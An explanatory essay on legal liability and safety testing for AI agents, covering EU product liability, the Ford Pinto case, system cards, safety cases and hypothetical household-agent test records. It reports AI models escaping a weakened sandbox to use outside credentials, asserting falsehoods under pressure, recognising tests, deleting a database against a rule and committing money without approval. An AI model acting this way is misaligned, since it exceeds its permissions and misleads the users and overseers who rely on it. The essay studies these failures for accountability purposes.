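The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. In a wrong-dose case, the prescription, the tablets and the order history would probably be enough. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the directive's preamble, this can include new documents compiled from existing evidence, such as a table of every mock order in which the agent chose the wrong strength. Freshfields warns that source code, algorithms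 and training data could also have to be disclosed, though judges can restrict who sees trade secrets. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as records of what the user approved.

The directive leaves several matters to national law, including how specific a request must be and whether third parties have to disclose anything. A claimant who sues only the integrator may therefore have trouble getting the developer's tests of the underlying model.

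Article 10 then lets the court presume part of the claimant's case in five situations.

| What the claimant can point to | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
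| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The first applies regardless of why the defendant failed to disclose, unlike the American instruction about destroyed files. The second can apply when a product lacks logging that the law requires. For the fifth, the preamble lists machine learning among the factors that can make proof too difficult, and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

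An integrator that never tested its agent has no test results to withhold, so the first presumption may not apply. But it would have difficulty rebutting the others. The user could argue that ordering double the prescribed strength is an obvious malfunction, much like the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. To rebut that, the integrator would need evidence that the agent was safe.

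### What Ford's crash tests proved

The best-known American case about a damaging test record is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), decided by the California Court of Appeal. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

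Ford had crash-tested the Pinto and its prototypes. At 21 mph, the fuel tank moved forward and punctured, and in at least one test fuel entered the driver's compartment. Modified versions passed. One set of changes, costing $15.30 per car, would have kept the tank safe at 34 to 38 mph. Accepted engineering practice was to redesign and retest a prototype that failed such a test, but Ford sold the Pinto without a fix.

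The claimants also had to show that managers knew. A former Ford executive testified that they did, and another engineer admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. A report presented at an April 1971 meeting recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add tank protection costing $4 to $8 per car. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced sum, finding substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" of probable injury. Because Ford was appealing, the court described the evidence in the light most favourable to the claimants.

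The famous Ford Pinto memo dealt with fires in rollover accidents across all American cars, and Ford wrote it for federal regulators, according to a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz that WardsAuto summarises. The memo dates from 1973, after Grimshaw's accident, and Schwartz says the trial judge did not let the claimants use it to support punitive damages. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* nevertheless repeats the myth that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burn deaths than to make an $11 repair to each Pinto. Newspapers have also reported that the appeals court ordered Ford to pay $125 million, an error that Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) corrects.

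The correction does not clear Ford, since the crash tests and the 1971 report were real, but it changes the lesson for an agent's integrator. The tests counted so heavily against Ford because it learned of a deadly fault, had cheap ways to fix it, and postponed the fixes to save money.

### Does liability discourage testing?

Firms and their lawyers sometimes draw a different lesson, that it is safer not to know. The argument has four premises:

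1. Tests produce written evidence of faults.
2. Injured people can obtain that evidence.
3. Evidence that a firm knew of a fault costs it more in court than evidence of its care saves.
4. A firm that never looked for the fault pays less.

If all four are true, a firm that wants to minimise its liability will test less, or at least write less down.

The first two premises are mostly right, and there is some evidence for the third. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* describes a 1999 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such injuries. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The paper also reports an experiment in which mock jurors read about a car accident. They were no less likely to award punitive damages when the company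 had done a sound cost-benefit analysis, and they imposed larger penalties on companies that put a higher value on life, apparently because the higher figure gave them a larger number to start from.

That experiment is about putting a price on lives, not testing. It suggests that a spreadsheet weighing injuries against savings is dangerous to show a jury, but it provides little evidence about how a jury would react to a log of 100,000 mock orders. Scholars also disagree about how well juries handle risk. Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages, and Lempert disputes their work in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

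The fourth premise is the weakest. Constructive knowledge removes most of the benefit of not looking, as the asbestos makers in *Borel* found. In the EU, a court may presume a defect that the firm has no data to disprove. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

The argument also leaves out the accidents that tests prevent. In the earlier cost example, the basic tests cost $400,000 a year and cut injuries from ten to four, with each injury costing $150,000. Even if the test record made the integrator lose all four cases, it would spend $1 million in total, compared with $1.5 million if it skipped the tests and lost all ten. Testing is therefore cheaper as long as an untested firm would pay for more than two-thirds of its injuries. The tests would have prevented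 60% of the injuries, so each victim could argue that testing would probably have prevented theirs.

The result changes if most victims never sue. If only a third sue, skipping the tests costs at most $500,000, and testing saves money only if the integrator's record helps it win more than half of the remaining cases. Punitive damages for a known fault could further weaken the financial case for testing. The argument for skipping tests is also more convincing for new risks that no reasonable firm would have looked for.

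One solution would be a legal privilege that lets a firm keep its own safety reviews out of litigation. American courts have mostly refused to create one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court held that no such privilege protected routine pre-accident safety reviews, because firms have many reasons to conduct them without it. Until legislators decide otherwise, a firm worried about its records can protect itself better by fixing the problems it finds than by relying on a privilege.

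### System cards as evidence

Developers publish system cards, which report the results of a model's tests, so a claimant can get one without discovery. The card can be evidence of what the developer knew, and it notifies integrators of the model's weaknesses. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An integrator that relied on that model's own report that it had paid a bill would struggle to claim it didn't know the report might be false.

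Unflattering comparisons give a jury more reason to trust a card. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, a comparison that a lawyer might have preferred to leave out.

A card also has to describe the model that people used. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour that Anthropic observed to earlier versions, which Anthropic had tested internally and shared with some outside pilot users. This helps Anthropic against a claim over the final version, but not against one by a pilot user. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had really come from Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the correction in a dated changelog, which does less damage in court than having the other side discover the error.

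Even a frank card is a summary that the developer chose to publish. Claimants will still want the logs behind it.

### Releasing a model with a known failure rate

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

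If someone sued over such behaviour, the claimant's lawyer would say, accurately, that Anthropic knew its model behaved this way in about one scenario in 32 and released it anyway. Anthropic's lawyer would answer, also accurately, that the company looked for the problem, cut the rate by more than 90% compared with Mythos 5, and told the public.

A firm is not reckless merely because it knows its failure rate, since any firm that tests thoroughly will find one. Ford lost because of what its managers did with their results. A large improvement over Mythos 5 resembles the redesign and retest that Ford skipped, but it does not prove that the remaining 3.1% failure rate was acceptable, or that nobody could have cheaply reduced it to 1%.

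A jury that heard only the household agent's failure rate in testing could not tell how many unauthorised payments to expect in use. That number also depends on how often the tested situation arises and how many of the payments other controls block. Suppose the agent pays with a card the user never offered in 3.1% of tests designed to induce this. If the same situation arises in 1 of every 1,000 real orders, 2 million orders a year would produce 2,000 such occasions and 62 unauthorised payments. A payment control that blocks 95% of them would leave about three. At a failure rate of 39%, there would be 780 before the control and 39 after it.

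For the release to look careful, the record would have to contain more than the rate:

- how often real use creates the tested situation, and how much harm a failure does
- the failure rate with the released product's controls switched on
- the other fixes the firm considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them
- the highest rate the firm would accept, set before it saw the results
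- what it told integrators, and what it would do if failures rose after release

Limits on access may help too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. But those safeguards are meant to stop people misusing the model, so they only partly answer a complaint that the model itself exceeded its permissions. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, so its rate in real use could be higher than 3.1%.

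If the record covers these points, the known rate is much better evidence of care than of conscious disregard. The record would help its author less in an EU court, because the published rate also helps to show that any defect was discoverable.

### What gives a record weight

| Feature | Why it matters in court |
|---|---|
| Date | It shows what the firm knew before the accident, and helps the document qualify as a business record |
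| Exact version | It connects the results to the agent that did the harm |
| Denominators | Three failures in 100 runs and three in 100,000 call for different decisions |
| Failures kept in | A file containing only passes looks edited, and discovery may turn up the rest |
| Independent testers | They have less reason to overlook a fault that would delay the launch |
| Named decision-maker | Someone can explain under oath what the firm knew and weighed |
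| Reasons for release | They show that the firm considered the remaining risk instead of ignoring it |

A testing record should define the denominator of each rate it reports, as well as give its size. Anthropic reported that some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in under 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is a single output from the model. At that rate, there could still be nearly 1,000 such actions in ten million completions. A long task can take dozens of completions, so the rate per task could be much higher.

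Outside evaluators can be more or less independent of the developer. METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The lack of payment supports METR's independence, but a claimant's lawyer could question Anthropic's role in editing the summary. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, so its work does not independently confirm the sandbox figures.

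A firm's own policies can raise the standard its testing record has to meet. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns that claimants may present ambitious internal policies as duties the firm set for itself and then failed to perform. If the integrator's policy promises 300,000 mock orders before every release and the integrator ran 20,000, the claimant will point to the shortfall. Och advises firms to adopt realistic policies and be able to prove that staff followed them.

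Naming the person who approved the release carries its own risk. Under the California rule in *Grimshaw*, a company could owe punitive damages if someone in a managerial role made the decision or approved it. At Ford, sign-off had passed from the engineers to their supervisors and on up to the vice presidents, which helped the claimants connect the crash tests to the people in charge. An integrator that names its decision-maker makes the same connection easier to prove. Being named also gives that person a strong reason to read the test results before signing.

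## Three testing records for one agent, judged

Suppose three companies each build a household agent on the same model and start selling it in the United States and the European Union in March 2027. Within a year, each agent has accidentally ordered tablets of twice the prescribed strength, deleted a family's photos and paid a forged invoice. The companies differ in what they tested before release and what they let their agents do. All the figures about them are invented.

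### The thin record

The thin record is five pages long. It contains the developer's published benchmark scores, a note that the agent completed 291 of 300 errands (97%), and a video made for investors in which the agent renews a prescription. Nobody wrote down what happened in the other nine errands. On the last page, the chief executive approves the launch with the words "Looks great, ship it." The agent can order, pay and delete without asking the user.

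### The middle record

The middle record is 200 pages long. The company followed the NIST framework, earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and kept a register of 40 risks, each with a rating and an owner. One entry is "agent orders wrong medicine". Over three weeks, a red team sent the model 4,000 hostile or confusing messages. About 600 concerned medicines, and the model named the right strength every time.

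But the testers only asked the model what it would order, and never connected it to a pharmacy, a bank or a photo library. By the rule of three, 600 correct answers suggest an error rate below 0.5% for answering questions about tablets. The accident happens because a pharmacy lists two strengths side by side and the agent clicks the wrong one, which no written question could have revealed.

Large developers also tie their safety work to recognised standards. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001. But the framework deals with catastrophic and systemic risks from OpenAI's models, so an integrator that copied its headings would plan for the wrong risks.

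### The strong record

The third company listed the ways its agent could fail and tested the finished agent for each one, with all its tools connected to mock services. These are the entries for the three accidents:

| Failure | Test | Result | Known gap | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength | 150,000 mock orders in 60 situations | No errors, after one fix and a full restart | Only five pharmacies, none with a slow website | The user must approve the strength shown in the pharmacy's own basket |
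| Deleted photos | 20,000 clean-ups of disposable photo libraries | Six deleted originals | Nobody checked how soon users notice | Deleted files stay for 30 days in a recycle bin that the agent cannot empty |
| Forged invoice | 5,000 forged invoices | Paid 40 | New wording may work better | The bank refuses any payment above $200 to a new payee |

The company set the strictest limits on the tasks the agent did worst on in testing. The agent paid 0.8% of forged invoices, which is too many for it to have unrestricted use of a bank account, so the company capped its payments.

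The company released the agent to 200 customers, then 5,000, then everyone. It had already written down what would stop the release: a payment above the cap, a deletion that bypassed the recycle bin, or a second wrong strength reaching the approval screen. Only one named executive could restart the release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The integrator also has to decide who can overrule its halt conditions, because they offer little protection if the sales director can waive them.

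The accidents still happen. One user approves the double-strength tablets without reading the screen, another notices after six weeks that the photos are missing, and a fraudster sends a bill for $180. Customers of the other two companies lose $5,000 each to the same fraudster.

### The verdicts

These verdicts are the author's application of the law to invented facts, and judges and juries could reasonably disagree with some of them.

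| | Thin record | Middle record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence: wrong dose | The company very probably loses, because a mock pharmacy and an approval screen would have cost little | It probably loses, because it listed the danger but never tested an order | It probably wins, because it tested orders, added the screen and can argue that more tests would have cost more than they saved |
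| US negligence: photos | It was careless, but a court may not treat files as property, and family photos have little market value | The same | It probably wins, because it kept deleted files for 30 days |
| US negligence: payment | The claim fails in many states because the loss is purely financial | The same | The same, and the company also has evidence of care |
| EU product liability: wrong dose | It loses, because it has nothing to rebut a presumed defect | It loses, because good answers to questions do not show that ordering is safe | It probably loses, because care is no defence and some users will foreseeably approve without reading |
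| EU product liability: photos | It loses, because the agent destroyed private data and nothing could restore it | The same | Uncertain: a court might find that the recycle bin made the agent as safe as the public can expect |
| EU product liability: payment | The directive does not cover the loss | The same | The same |
| US Federal Trade Commission: all three | It risks an unfairness charge like the one against Rite Aid | It runs some risk, because it never tested the product it sold | A charge is unlikely unless its advertising promised more than its tests showed |

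The middle record protects its company less than its 200 pages suggest. The register proves that someone identified the danger before release, so the claimant's lawyer will ask why nobody then placed even one mock order. The red-teaming helps somewhat, because a company that spent three weeks looking for faults is less likely to owe punitive damages for consciously disregarding safety.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably do not cover a household agent. If they did, the thin and middle records would both lack the required test reports on the finished system. The company with the strong record could meet more of the requirements, but it would still have to show that it set suitable error limits before testing.

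### Where the strong record does not help

Under strict liability, the most careful of the three companies would probably still pay for the wrong dose. In the earlier cost example, two people a year took the wrong tablets even after the basic tests and the confirmation screen. If all 2 million orders came from the EU and each injury cost $150,000, claims would total $300,000 a year, or 15 cents an order. The company would have to raise its price or buy insurance to cover them.

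A similar problem arises when a type of failure is known but individual cases can't be predicted. If hidden text in an email had made the agent delete the photos, an American jury could decide that the recycle bin was a reasonable response to that risk. In Europe, the development-risk defence would probably fail, as it did in cases about infected blood and exploding bottles.

The user who lost $180 may have no claim. Under the strong record, this user's only protection is the spending cap, which prevented a loss of $5,000.

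### The strong record as a safety case

A judge who received the strong record would still have to work out why 150,000 mock orders and an approval screen make the agent safe enough. A safety case sets out that reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

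*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an engineer arguing that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The engineer first defines which pump is meant, what counts as routine use and how much risk is acceptable. The engineer then argues separately that the maker has dealt with each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

The household agent's case for the wrong dose might look like this:

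- **Claim:** An adult who uses version 1.0 to reorder medicines from five named pharmacies is very unlikely to receive the wrong strength.
- **Argument:** For that to happen, the agent must choose the wrong strength and the user must approve it.
- **Evidence:** The agent made no errors in 150,000 mock orders. In a trial, 400 users saw a wrong strength on the approval screen, and 200 noticed.
- **Counter-evidence:** The other 200 users approved the order. The agent seems to have recognised some of the mock pharmacies as tests, and nobody tried a slow website.

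The argument connecting evidence to a safety claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The household agent's clean test orders likewise prove little until someone explains why they resemble real ones.

A long argument is also fragile. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part must hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only 70% overall (0.95 to the seventh power). Separate safeguards against the same danger make the argument stronger. For example, the approval screen may still protect the user if the mock orders are unrealistic.

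*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which AI agents often lack. The claim about the household agent is therefore limited to a specific version and five pharmacies. If the company adds a sixth pharmacy or changes the model, it has to revise the case.

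### UL 4600 and OpenAI's safety cases

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. ULSE, the non-profit that publishes the standard, explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* that it calls for claims, arguments and evidence throughout a product's life. ULSE gives the example of a self-driving truck, whose developer has to consider what happens when mud covers a sensor, what evidence supports the answer and what risk remains.

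UL says the standard does not set acceptable levels of risk, and The Robot Report quotes a statement that conformance "is not a guarantee". An integrator that borrowed this approach would therefore still have to defend its own error rate.

Philip Koopman, who testified about Toyota's software in *Bookout*, was a principal contributor to UL 4600. His *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a company needs an independent assessor, who can be one of its own employees. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The company does not have to show the safety case to outsiders, but an American claimant could still demand it in discovery.

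ULSE also describes a bill before Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require manufacturers to produce a safety case showing that an autonomous truck is at least as safe as an ordinary one. A similar rule for the household agent might compare it with people who order their own medicines, but someone would first have to measure how often people order the wrong strength.

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its most capable models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model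 moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

This is a useful model for the integrator because the review comes before each wider release, when the company can still stop it. The integrator would also need its own case for the finished agent.

### Confirmation bias

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to release the product. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the crash, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without any help from the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including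 the one that caused the fire.

Haddon-Cave complains that such documents argue that equipment is safe instead of asking why it might be dangerous. According to Hawkins, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson makes much the same criticism. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some objections to safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection.

The bias can affect the tests as well as the argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers may choose tasks that are less likely to expose a dangerous capability. The household agent's engineers could build mock pharmacies that look like the websites their agent already handles well.

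Their remedy is to have the team attack its own case first, then colleagues from elsewhere in the company, and finally outsiders. They report that an outside review of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch. That is one anecdote, but people with no stake in a system's release could plausibly find faults that its engineers missed.

Reviewers often arrive too late to change much. Hawkins therefore recommends that the people writing the argument look for challenges after every step, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends building a countercase alongside the main one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each objection, its source and the parts of the argument it affects. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for objections can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial.

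Haddon-Cave wanted to rename these documents "risk cases", keep them short and have the people who operate the equipment help write them. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases as a method. Still, it works well to have the company write the case and outsiders review it, because the company's engineers know the product and the outsiders have less reason to defend it.

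OpenAI is trying a version of outside review. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A small integrator could not host four research groups, but it could pay a security firm to attack its agent for a week and keep the firm's objections in the file.

In court, the company's best answer to a charge of bias would be evidence that a reviewer's objection changed the product. Suppose a reviewer noticed that the approval screen showed the agent's summary of the order. If the agent misread 10 mg as 5 mg, the user would approve "5 mg" and receive the wrong tablets. Suppose the company then changed the screen to show the pharmacy's basket. A dated note of the objection and the change would be hard to dismiss as mere paperwork.

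### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao argues that reasonable care should depend on how the developer designed the agent. Under Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent should:

- describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval first
- show how certain it is and where its information came from
- check during long or sensitive tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal
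- leave tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. An approval step for large commitments would have given him a chance to refuse, whatever the agent's benchmark scores.

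Yao's standard is attractive because a court can apply it without much knowledge of machine learning. An expert can inspect the code, the interface and the logs to see whether the features exist, which Yao calls a matter of "system design, not statistical inference". If the company kept poor logs, the court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable. Feakins and colleagues likewise emphasise design, arguing that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

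But a feature can exist without working. If the company with the thin record had added an approval screen the night before launch and never tried it, an inspector would find the screen in the code but couldn't tell from that whether it showed the right strength, or whether the agent could get around the $200 payment cap by splitting a $600 bill into three payments. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so despite a written rule against destructive commands.

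Users may also stop reading approval requests. Yao concedes that people may get used to them, and that researchers still need to test the standard. In the earlier cost example, the screen prevented two of the four remaining injuries a year. If only 1 in 20 users noticed the wrong strength, an average of 3.8 would remain.

Tests are therefore still necessary, but good design can greatly reduce how many a company needs. A payment cap in the bank's software does not vary randomly the way the agent's choices do, so a few dozen tests covering every way to pay might be enough, whereas showing that the agent rarely picks the wrong tablets took 150,000 orders. In a safety case, Yao's features would support the argument that the agent is safe, and the tests would be the evidence that those features work.

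The company also has to test what happens when users turn approvals off, because results from the agent's normal mode are little evidence of how it behaves without the screen. Yao thinks a user who makes an informed and specific choice to turn them off may recover less, but that this choice would not excuse a design that then let the agent do anything.

### A small clinic and a tennis club

A clinic that gives the household agent to 500 patients does not need a 200-page file. Barrett and colleagues accept that lower-risk systems can justify less assurance work, and Haddon-Cave wants safety documents to be succinct and proportionate. Its patients still face a serious danger, but the integrator has already done most of the testing, so the clinic can concentrate on how its own use differs.

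Suppose the clinic prescribes 30 medicines. It could read the integrator's test summary, then order each medicine ten times in the integrator's mock pharmacy. By the rule of three, 300 orders without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%, so this test would not find rare faults, but it might reveal that the agent confuses two brands the clinic often prescribes. The clinic could record in three pages the results, who will watch for complaints, and what would make it turn ordering off. If the integrator refuses to explain its tests, the clinic has a good reason not to use the agent.

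A low-stakes agent needs even less. Suppose an agent can only book tennis courts at one club, for $10 each. If it makes 50,000 bookings a year and gets 1% wrong, the expected annual loss is $5,000. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care would include a $1,000 set of tests that halved the errors, because the tests would save $2,500. It would not require anything close to the $400,000 programme for medicines. An afternoon of trial bookings and a page of notes might be enough.

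That holds only while the agent's permissions are as narrow as its task. If the tennis agent can also read its user's email and pay with a saved card, a forged invoice could cost the user far more than a court booking, so the company needs to test for fraud.
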